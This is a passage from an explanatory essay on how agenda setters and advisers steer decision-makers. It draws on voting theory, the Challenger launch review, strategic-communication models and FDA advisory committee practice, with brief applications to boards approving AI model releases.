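They can also influence what she thinks will happen if she says no. Suppose that rejection would really mean a month's delay and then a cautious launch, at 80 on the scale. A launch-minded drafter could then get her to accept 40. If she wrongly believes that rejection means no launch ever, the drafter can get 20. Oregon voters made the same kind of mistake about state aid. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) extends the Romer and Rosenthal model to cases in which only the setter knows what rejection would bring. Voters can then learn something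 about the default from the proposal, and a clever setter drafts it with that in mind. A chief executive in this position should treat the terms she is offered as evidence about what would happen if she refused.

### The order of the votes

Setters who arrange the order of voting have influence even when every option reaches the floor. The three board members from the earlier example rank their options like this:

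| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Full launch | Limited launch | Delay |
| Ben | Limited launch | Delay | Full launch |
| Carla | Delay | Full launch | Limited launch |

Whichever option they vote on last wins, so a chair who wants the delay has them choose between the two launches first.

The economists Plott and Levine had a chance to try this out in a large flying club they belonged to, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft, and preliminary meetings had narrowed the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about the remaining options and were to choose by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

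The club cannot vote on every pair out of several hundred fleets, so someone has to break the choice into a series of questions, such as how many aircraft the club should own and then whether one of them should be a larger type. Each answer eliminates many fleets. A member who votes for a small fleet because it is cheaper may later find that the only small fleets left are ones she dislikes.

One club meeting can't show how much the agenda contributed, since the members might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Plott and Levine therefore also ran experiments with committees. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone could apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not yet know how wide that range was.

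*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up to these experiments, describes the effect as clearly established where the experimenters severely restricted conversation among committee members. The effect may apply less well to a boardroom, because directors can telephone each other the night before. If Anna and Ben find that they both prefer the limited launch to the delay, they can agree to vote for it from the start.

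A more recent experiment suggests that a chair can keep an advantage even when members talk and trade favours. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, a committee voted on a known series of separate proposals, each of which could pass or fail. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals, and chairs who controlled the order used it to benefit themselves. The other members did little to punish them, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did. The best place on an agenda evidently depends on the procedure, and a chair who knows the procedure well has an edge.

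### From three options to any outcome

With three options, the chair's choice is limited. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when voters disagree about two or more issues at once, a chain of proposals can almost always lead the group from any starting point to any outcome the chair wants. A majority prefers each proposal in the chain to the one before. As Feld, Grofman and Miller explain, choices then appear open to almost unlimited agenda control. The group can end up with a result that nearly everyone likes less than the starting point.

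A plan for releasing an AI model has at least two such issues, for example how many people get access and which functions the developer switches off. So the theorem could apply to a board that votes on the details. Taken literally, it would mean that majority voting puts no limit on whoever writes the agenda.

Feld and colleagues think that this overstates the danger. A group is much easier to move towards the centre of its members' opinions than away from it. A setter who wants an extreme result may need a long and strange series of proposals, which people would presumably notice. Feld and colleagues expect plausible agendas to end in the central area.

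Another objection is that McKelvey assumed voters don't look ahead, and choose whichever of the two options they like better in each vote. Anna can do better. She can see that the full launch, her favourite, would lose the second round to the delay, which she likes least, while the limited launch would beat the delay. So she votes for the limited launch in the first round, and it becomes the overall winner instead of the delay, the last option on the agenda.

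A chair who expects this can adapt. If she wants the delay, she should put the full launch last, because the delay beats it. The board members foresee that if the limited launch won the first round, it would lose to the full launch in the second, so Ben and Carla vote for the delay. With three options and a cycle, foresight changes which order the chair should choose but doesn't take away her power over the outcome.

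With more options, voters' foresight does limit the setter, at least if the setter must announce all the proposals and their order beforehand. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that such a setter can't obtain an option that the default "covers". The default covers an option if a majority prefers the default to that option, and everything that beats the default also beats that option. When a policy has several dimensions, this often rules out many options.

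For some years, the standard view was that strategic voters limit the setter's power. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a paper in the *American Political Science Review*, objected that the theorists had considered only agendas in which proposals compete in a simple sequence. Congress and many committees often use other types. When the paper's analysis included every type found in common parliamentary practice, the setter regained some of its lost influence, even over strategic voters.

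### When looking ahead does not help

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, removed a different restriction. Their setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, rather than announcing a series in advance. Whatever wins a round becomes the default for the next, and the group adopts whatever wins the last one. The voters look ahead perfectly. Ali and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the setter gets her favourite policy regardless of where the group starts, even though she can't bind herself to any later proposal.

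Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, an earlier version of the work, give an example that is small enough to follow through. There are four policies and three voters, and the setter herself has no vote:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

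The default is Z. All three voters prefer Z to W, so the setter seems unable to get W. If the series were fixed in advance, the best she could get from these voters would be X.

Suppose first that she can make only one proposal. Y is the only policy that a majority prefers to Z, so she proposes Y and it passes. By the same reasoning, if the last round starts from Y, she will get X, and if it starts from X, she will get W.

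If she can make two proposals, she offers Y first. If the voters accept it, the last round starts from Y and ends at X. If they refuse, it starts from Z and ends at Y. A first-round vote for Y is therefore a vote for X over Y as the final outcome. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X, so Y passes, and X replaces it in the last round.

With three proposals, she again begins with Y. If the voters accept it, the two remaining rounds start from Y and end at W. If they refuse, those rounds start from Z and end at X, as before. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y. They then accept X in the second round and W in the third.

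Voters 1 and 3 have now voted yes three times and ended up with a policy that both like less than Z, the policy they started with. Neither made a mistake, because a "no" in the first round would not have kept Z. The setter could then have found a different majority to move the group to X. To stop her, they would have to promise each other to refuse every offer, and voter 3 would break that promise in the last round to get Y.

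The result depends on several conditions, including one that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. For every policy other than the setter's favourite, there must be another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. In the usual models of voting on several issues, this is almost certain to hold when there are at least three issues. It also holds if the setter can attach money or local favours to a proposal. A setter can therefore gain by bundling a simple question with others, even ones the group has already settled to her satisfaction.

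The setter also needs enough rounds, and one of them must be final. Three rounds are enough under majority rule if she can attach side payments. But Ali and colleagues point to earlier models without a final round, in which the possibility of endless reconsideration severely limits her power. A setter with no natural deadline therefore has a reason to invent one. Unlike the thesis jury that receives its file too late to object, the voters here have plenty of time and understand everything, but the deadline still helps the setter.

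The last condition is that one person makes all the proposals. An Athenian who disliked the way things were going could propose something else, and the setter's calculations would no longer have held.

This theorem assumes perfectly rational voters and doesn't measure how often real setters succeed. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural power. Those findings fit the theory, but chairs have other sources of influence, including seniority and staff.

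The theorem also shows why it matters whether a board or a single person signs off on a release. A chief executive who decides alone and has consistent preferences can't fall into this trap, because once her favourite option is the default, she has no reason to accept another proposal. She is still vulnerable to a bad default and to a drafter who withholds alternatives. A board that decides by majority is vulnerable to both, and also to the order of the proposals.

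## The Challenger launch review: evidence lost on the way up

The NASA officials who approved the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger could order a delay whenever they wanted, so they were not under a closed rule. They had just postponed this launch because of wind. But they depended on several layers of review for what they knew about the rocket, and the night before the launch, the most important warning stopped two levels below the top. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

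### Four levels of certification

In NASA's flight readiness review, each level certified its part of the shuttle to the level above, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

| Level | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, including Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket boosters | Certify in writing that their parts were ready to fly |
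| III | NASA project managers. For the boosters this was Lawrence Mulloy at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who reported to Stanley Reinartz | Review the contractors' certificates and endorse them |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at the Johnson Space Center | Obtain endorsements for every part of the shuttle |
| I | Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight | Chair the final review and decide |

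Moore's review took place on 15 January, about two weeks before the launch. A Mission Management Team took over responsibility for the shuttle's readiness 48 hours before lift-off and dealt with anything new. Senior officials routinely encouraged people to report late problems.

The system was good in theory, and NASA followed every step for Challenger. The reviews produced several inches of paper, but none of it mentioned the problem that destroyed the shuttle.

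### What the earlier reviews dropped

Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure, though the designers had expected it to close. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup, so the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. But managers kept citing the second ring as a reason for confidence.

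In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and hot gas got past the first ring in two of the main joints. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely. The Commission found that this warning was in an 18-page briefing that Mulloy took to a review at Marshall. By the time the matter reached Level I, the briefing had been replaced by a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature.

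That summer engineers found that on one flight a ring in another joint had never sealed. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal notice that someone must resolve the problem or justify flying with it before the next launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required constraints to be reported to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about this one.

The constraint then dropped out of the tracking system too. In December a director at Marshall wanted long-open problems closed, and Thiokol asked NASA to close this one although the repair was unfinished. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error and the reason the constraint did not come up in Challenger's review.

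Some of the evidence did reach headquarters. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in detail on the damaged rings and recommended that flights continue while engineers worked on a repair. The Commission thought the history in that briefing was bad enough to require action before the next flight.

### The teleconference of 27 January

After the postponement on 27 January, NASA rescheduled the launch for 9:38 the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah met for an hour and came out alarmed, because this was far colder than anything they had experience with.

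They first spoke to Marshall's managers at 5:45 that evening. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, understood them to be asking for a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into, and he did not call Aldrich. This gatekeeping began before the main discussion, and Reinartz later confirmed to the Commission that he had decided to keep the matter from Level II.

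The second call, at 8:45, had 34 participants in three places. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, explained that a cold O-ring is harder and fills a gap more slowly, and compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The joint opens within a fraction of a second of ignition. If the first ring seals late, gas gets past it, and by then the second ring may have lost contact with the metal. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact as the gap widened, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

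Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the recommendation: do not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

Someone on the line objected that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could hardly be the explanation. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was much worse. When he was asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

Better numbers were available. The managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had damaged rings, and these were scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. They did not look at the flights without damage. The Commission later put the two together:

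| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. That slightly overstates the case, since the dividing line was chosen with knowledge of the results. The table can't show what would happen at 26°F, but it would have answered the objection about the warm flight. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever done the analysis, and the engineers who opposed the launch missed it too, so nobody seems to have hidden it.

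### How Thiokol reversed its advice

Mulloy rejected the engineers' reasoning. He recalled saying at some point that evening that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April under such a rule. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

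In practice, Thiokol had a veto, and the launch could go ahead only if the company withdrew its objection. Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the photographs and sketches again until they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. The senior manager, Jerald Mason, said this had to be a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers.

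Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that the booster would fail, and he couldn't. In effect, the default had changed from "no launch" to "launch" without anyone announcing it. Lund said he did not notice the change until several days later.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

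When the call resumed, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing against the launch after the call ended. The NASA managers there told him it was not his concern.

### What the top officials heard

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to tell him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the two-hour argument about whether the boosters would work. Mulloy reasoned that Level III had resolved the issue and that no launch rule had been broken. At five in the morning, he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it. Lucas was outside the decision chain and didn't pass this on.

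Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the launch site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. This is plausible, since even Hardy had refused to go against the contractor, though people have strong reasons to say such things after a disaster. As far as the O-rings were concerned, Moore made the same decision he would have made without a review.

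Aldrich did hear one contractor's worry directly. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was concerned that ice on the launch tower could damage the shuttle, and the president of its shuttle division told his staff to make sure NASA understood that launching was unsafe. At the nine o'clock meeting that morning, a Rockwell vice president said that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich understood this to mean that launching carried a small extra risk, and the Commission agreed that Rockwell's position had been ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident, but the exchange shows that direct access to the decision-maker helps much less if the message is too hedged to be recognised as a "no".

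### Misconduct or habit

The Commission called the decision process flawed. It thought that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems and solve them internally, and that they had waived launch constraints at the expense of safety.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), concluded instead that the launch was a terrible mistake that involved no misconduct. She called what went wrong the "normalization of deviance", in which departures from a standard gradually become the standard. Engineers found damage, studied it, fixed or explained it, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. When damage recurred, they compared it with what they had accepted before. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* quotes her as saying that this went on until accepting failure was routine. The system did not seem to be failing at the time,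 because people were following the prescribed procedures.

The Commission's evidence shows this process at work. The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. By 1984 reviewers were accepting erosion of up to 0.090 inches, on the ground that a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had still sealed in a test, a margin of about 5%. In 1985 one ring lost 0.171 inches, and the flights continued. Engineers may have made the damage worse when they responded to it by raising the air pressure used to check the nozzle joints for leaks. The higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty, and hot gas could later reach the rings through those holes. As the test pressure rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

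The two accounts of the joint's history are closer than they first appear, because the Commission also found that managers had come to see erosion as an unavoidable and acceptable risk. The idea that people followed the rules is only partly right, since the launch constraint should have gone to Level II. The more important disagreement is about the remedy. NASA could replace managers who behaved badly, but if Vaughan is right, conscientious successors would probably do the same thing.

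In 2003, seventeen years after the Challenger disaster, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, after a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during the launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated these strikes without enough engineering justification, and that the safety staff who were supposed to provide checks and balances had been silent. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*, the board thought managers had undone the lessons of Challenger over time.

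This supports Vaughan but is not independent confirmation, because, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes, she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents.

Under NASA's current formal dissent procedure, someone who disagrees with a decision on a matter of substance can require that it go to the next level of management. Where time allows, the two sides write down together the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The level above that also receives notice, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. Under this rule, Reinartz could not have kept a declared dissent from Aldrich. But someone has to declare the dissent, and when Reinartz asked for objections on 27 January, the engineers who had argued for hours said nothing. Boisjoly testified that he had seen no point in doing more.

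### Why biased advice becomes vague

Moore might have done better if he had been more suspicious and asked more questions, but two economic models suggest that this would not have been enough, because an adviser can steer even a perfectly rational authority who knows exactly what the adviser wants.

The first model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), concerns an adviser who knows something the authority cannot check and can say anything without penalty. Suppose he knows the risk of a launch on a scale from 0 to 100, where every value is equally likely before he reports. The authority wants the level of precautions to match the risk, but the adviser wants it 10 points lower.

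If she believed exact figures, he would report 60 when the risk was 70. She would expect this and add 10, he would then lower his figure further, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But they can still use broad categories. Suppose "low" means anything from 0 to 70 and "high" means anything from 70 to 100. When she hears "low" she sets precautions at 35, the middle of that range, and when she hears "high" she sets them at 85. At a true risk of 70 the adviser would like precautions of 60, which is 25 away from both, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. He prefers "low" when the risk is below 70 and "high" when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

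Sobel and Crawford prove that the adviser in their model always, in effect, divides the scale into ranges and reports only which one the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the advice can be. In this example, a gap of 2 points allows up to five ranges, a gap of 10 allows up to two, and at 25 or more the authority learns nothing.

The categories are also unequal in size. The reassuring one covers 70% of the scale, so the authority learns least when the adviser says what he would like her to believe. NASA's word "acceptable" was similarly broad, covering everything from a little soot to a ring that had never sealed. The resemblance doesn't show that anyone was being strategic, and if Vaughan is right, the managers who used the word believed it.

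### How an honest test can mislead

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that if the adviser designs the test, it is not enough to demand test results instead of opinions and require the adviser to report them truthfully.

Their example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the outcome to a judge. The same numbers can be applied to a safety review. Suppose 30 of every 100 systems are safe, and the authority approves a system if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The developer wants approval whether or not the system is safe. Both know all of this, but neither knows which systems are safe.

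With no test, she rejects everything, because 30% is below her threshold. With a perfect test, she approves the 30 safe systems. The developer can do better with a test that passes every safe system and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Of the 70 unsafe systems, 30 pass and 40 fail. In all, 60 systems pass, and half of them are safe. A pass therefore raises her confidence to 50%, and she approves all 60.

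She knows how the test works and why he chose it, and every result she sees is true. Approving a system that passed is still reasonable for her, since the chance that it is safe is as high as she requires. But the test doesn't help her make more correct decisions. Without it, she would have rejected all 100 systems and been right about the 70 unsafe ones. With it, she is right about the 30 safe systems she approves and the 40 unsafe ones she rejects, which is also 70 in total. The voter in the school budget model was in much the same position, because the proposer took all the gain there as well.

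The developer's success depends on her threshold. In general, his best test wins approval for a share of systems equal to the share that are safe divided by the threshold, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If she can bind herself to approve only at 90%, he has to offer a much better test:

| Per 100 systems | Safe ones approved | Unsafe ones approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
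| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Developer's best test, threshold 50% | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Developer's best test, threshold 90% | 30 | about 3 | about 97 |

So an authority can gain by committing in advance to a stricter standard than she would apply case by case. The commitment has to be credible, because if the developer expects her to accept a 50% result once she sees it, he will design the test for 50%.

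A strict authority still leaves the developer some advantage. The economist Matthew Robertson extended the courtroom example to a judge who is far more worried about convicting the innocent than about acquitting the guilty. The prosecutor still gains, provided he does not underestimate how worried she is. The same condition applies in the safety example, where a developer who designs for 50% when the authority requires 60% gets nothing approved.

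Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer cannot distort or conceal a result. They show that the outcome is the same if he can withhold results, as long as the authority knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he reports. She can then treat a missing result as bad news. The assumption is most realistic where the law requires disclosure or where researchers must register a study before starting it. It fits Challenger badly, because Moore didn't know what Marshall had left out.

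The model does draw attention to the choice of tests, which is easy to overlook when checking whether the results are honest. The Commission found that Thiokol had test-fired its motors horizontally, although they fly upright, and that nobody had required the test motor to match the flight configuration. There is no sign that anyone arranged this to win approval, but a pass was weaker evidence than it appeared. A company that writes the capability tests for its own AI model makes similar choices.

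### When proposal power pays for itself

Giving advisers as little power as possible can backfire, although these results might suggest doing so. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) explain why in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*. They start from a puzzle about the US House of Representatives, which sets its own rules by majority vote yet has often agreed to consider a committee's bill under a closed rule. In the late 1870s it even passed major bills under motions that allowed neither amendment nor debate.

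Their explanation is that expertise takes work, and a committee will do the work only if it expects to influence the result. Under an open rule, the House suspects the committee of using its knowledge to get its own way, and rewrites the bill. The committee foresees this and doesn't study the subject, so the House legislates in ignorance. Under a closed rule, the committee gets more of what it wants, so it has more reason to study the subject. The House can also infer more from what the committee proposes.

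With invented numbers, suppose the committee loses 5 points by studying a problem, and the knowledge is worth 3 points to it under an open rule and 8 under a closed rule. It then studies the problem only under the closed rule. If the House would lose 20 points from an uninformed decision and 6 from the committee's slant, it is better off by 14 when it gives up its right to amend. If it would lose 25 from the slant, it should keep that right.

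Gilligan and Krehbiel find that a closed rule is worthwhile when the two sides' preferences are not too far apart and expertise is not too hard to acquire. This differs from the school budget model, in which voters already knew what they wanted and a closed rule could only hurt them. It fits better with Aghion and Tirole's finding that an agent makes less effort when the principal is likely to overrule him. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the House can also see whether the committee has studied the issue, though not what it learned. An authority that can't see this can't limit closed rules to the committees that did study the issue.

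They mention two other ways to get informed advice: appoint members whose preferences are closer to those of the full body, or make expertise easier to acquire. Thiokol made it harder. Its O-ring task force had the loyal support of only eight to ten engineers, and other departments resisted helping them. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a manager involved in the work, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". Boisjoly had been trying since that month to get more data on how cold affected the rings, but he still didn't have it when NASA asked him for numbers at the teleconference.

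## Drug and vaccine advisory committees in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, gets much of its outside advice from advisory committees that normally meet in public. The record lists how each member voted, so senior officials can easily see any dissent. By contrast, the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch argued their case on a private call, and the officials who could have stopped the launch never heard about the argument.

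The FDA influences the advice by deciding whether to call a meeting, what the members read beforehand and which question they vote on. Unlike the Athenian Council, which framed questions for an Assembly to decide, the FDA frames questions for its own advisers and then makes the decision itself.

Another committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Its recommendations have more practical force because federal law requires most private health plans to pay for the vaccines it recommends. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all its members.

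### How the FDA asks for advice

A committee usually has nine standing members, who serve for one to four years, according to the FDA's introduction for the public. Most are doctors or scientists, and committees usually include a consumer representative and an industry representative. The agency can add temporary members for a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings, at which temporary members made up half of the participants.

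There is little sign that the FDA used temporary members to pack panels, though it could. The temporary members' recommendation matched the agency's later action in 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for the permanent members, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The director of the division reviewing a drug usually decides whether to involve a committee. *Convening Advisory Committee Meetings*, a draft guidance (FDA, 2008), lists three reasons to do so: strong public interest, controversy, or a need for special expertise. One example it gives is a serious scientific disagreement among FDA staff. If a drug's active ingredient is new, the law requires the FDA either to refer the drug to a committee before approving it or to summarise in its decision letter why it did not, so the agency can write its reason after it has decided.

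If there is a meeting, FDA staff prepare briefing documents analyzing the evidence, and both the staff and the company present their case. The public typically sees the documents only two business days before the meeting. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*, asked for five to seven.

The FDA also writes the committee's questions. In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings*, the FDA (2008) tells its staff to avoid leading questions and to explain what a question means before the vote. Members vote simultaneously, because people who vote in turn may follow earlier voters. Members can explain their votes afterwards. A chair who wants a vote on something the FDA did not ask should first check with the agency's officials in the room, who consider whether the question fits the announced topic and whether it would undermine the screening for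 conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons to check, but the advisers still need the agency's agreement to vote on a question of their own.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the wording of voting questions can differ a great deal even when the decision is the same. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, members voted on whether the FDA should delay approval until it had the results of a clinical trial. Both times they voted for a delay, but the FDA approved the drug before the results were available. Someone who wants to wait for more data can easily vote for a delay, but might hesitate to vote that a drug does not work. It is still unknown how much such wording changes votes.

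### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of them. In three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee, for example by turning down a drug the committee had supported.

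Daval and colleagues covered 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and could compare 298 votes with the FDA's later actions. The FDA acted in line with the vote 88% of the time. It eventually approved 97% of new drugs that got a favourable vote and withheld approval from 67% of those that got an unfavourable one. When it departed from the committee's advice on a new drug, it was usually more lenient.

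The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or softer than its advisers. Most of the difference probably comes from how long the researchers waited before comparing, since Zhang and colleagues looked only one year ahead. Daval and colleagues report both a one-year figure and a later one for new drugs:

| Date of comparison | Approved after a "yes" | Not approved after a "no" | FDA stricter | FDA more lenient |
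|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) | 22 | 8 |
| 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 5 | 20 |

(The second row leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.)

One year after the vote, the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 22 of 30 disagreements, close to the three-quarters that Zhang and colleagues found. By late 2022 it was more lenient in 20 of 25, partly because some drugs with a "yes" had taken longer than a year to win approval. Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a "yes" and 700 days after a "no". A company can produce new evidence in nearly two years, and an approval based on better data is not really an override. The eight approvals within a year of a "no" are closer to overrides.

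When new data arrived after a committee had voted against a drug, the FDA could ask the committee to vote again. It did this for six drugs, and approved each one after the committee voted in favor. In most cases, however, it approved the drug without consulting the committee again.

The study by Zhang and colleagues included 27 advisory committee votes on safety measures for drugs already on the market. Thirteen ended in disagreement, and in 12 of those the FDA had not taken the recommended action within a year, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019). Daval and colleagues used a longer follow-up and found agreement in 23 of 26 safety votes. The samples differ, but the FDA may often be slow to act on safety measures rather than opposed to them.

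As Aghion and Tirole's model showed, high agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees is weak evidence that the committees influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants. Zhang told Brennan that reducing a meeting to one yes-or-no question loses the hesitation members express when they vote.

The number of meetings is better evidence of the FDA's own choices. It fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees had reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010, but only 6% in 2021. Meetings are expensive, and the pandemic may have contributed to the decline. But an agency that expects unwelcome advice can also avoid it by not convening a committee, and agreement rates don't count votes that were never held. In 2021 the vaccine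 advisers declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and the FDA authorised it a few months later without reconvening them.

### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA's best-known departure from its advisers' recommendation concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug's clinical trials had failed by June 2019, when the FDA and Biogen set up a working group to re-examine the data. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email discussions between them over the following year.

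In November 2020 the FDA brought the drug before its committee on nervous system drugs. The agency and Biogen wrote the briefing document together, which the FDA had previously done only for cancer drugs. The congressional investigators concluded that the document did not adequately reflect the differing views within the FDA, according to Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022). Biogen responded by quoting an FDA review that had found no evidence of anything inappropriate in the early contacts, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Congressional report*. That review addressed the contacts before Biogen applied for approval, not the fairness of the committee's briefing.

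The joint document did not persuade the members, who voted almost unanimously against approval because they saw too little evidence that the drug helped patients.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, but on a different basis. It used its accelerated approval pathway, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients would notice. For aducanumab, the surrogate was a reduction in amyloid plaque in the brain. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* points out that the FDA had never asked the committee whether this surrogate was acceptable. The FDA gave the company up to nine years to complete a trial to confirm that the drug worked.

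By September three members of the committee had resigned, some protesting that the process had "made a mockery" of its role. The FDA had asked the committee about one justification for approval, got a "no", and then relied on another that the members had no chance to vote on. An agency may have good reasons to reconsider the legal basis for a decision, but the FDA had seven months in which it could have called the committee back.

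The lack of a second vote also makes the case hard to classify. The FDA's leaders knew the committee's view and disagreed with it, whereas NASA's case involved a failure to pass evidence upwards. The committee had no effect on the approval, but its public "no" gave critics outside the agency something definite to cite. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, later restricted its coverage of the drug, which effectively ended the drug's commercial prospects. Medicare might have done this without the vote, since the FDA's own staff had also said the evidence fell short of the usual standard.

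### Fewer meetings and a new kind of panel

The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It went against the committee three times, approving two drugs after a "no" vote and rejecting one after a "yes". The disagreement rate was 43%, up from 16% in the previous five years. Seven meetings are too few to establish that the underlying rate rose, because three or more disagreements would occur about 9% of the time even if it had stayed at 16%.

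The fall in meetings was at least partly deliberate. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he thought meetings about individual drugs were unnecessary because they repeated the agency's own review and took a tremendous amount of work. He later seemed to retract this, and resigned in November over an unrelated matter. But the FDA held no meeting on a drug between July 2025 and the end of April 2026.

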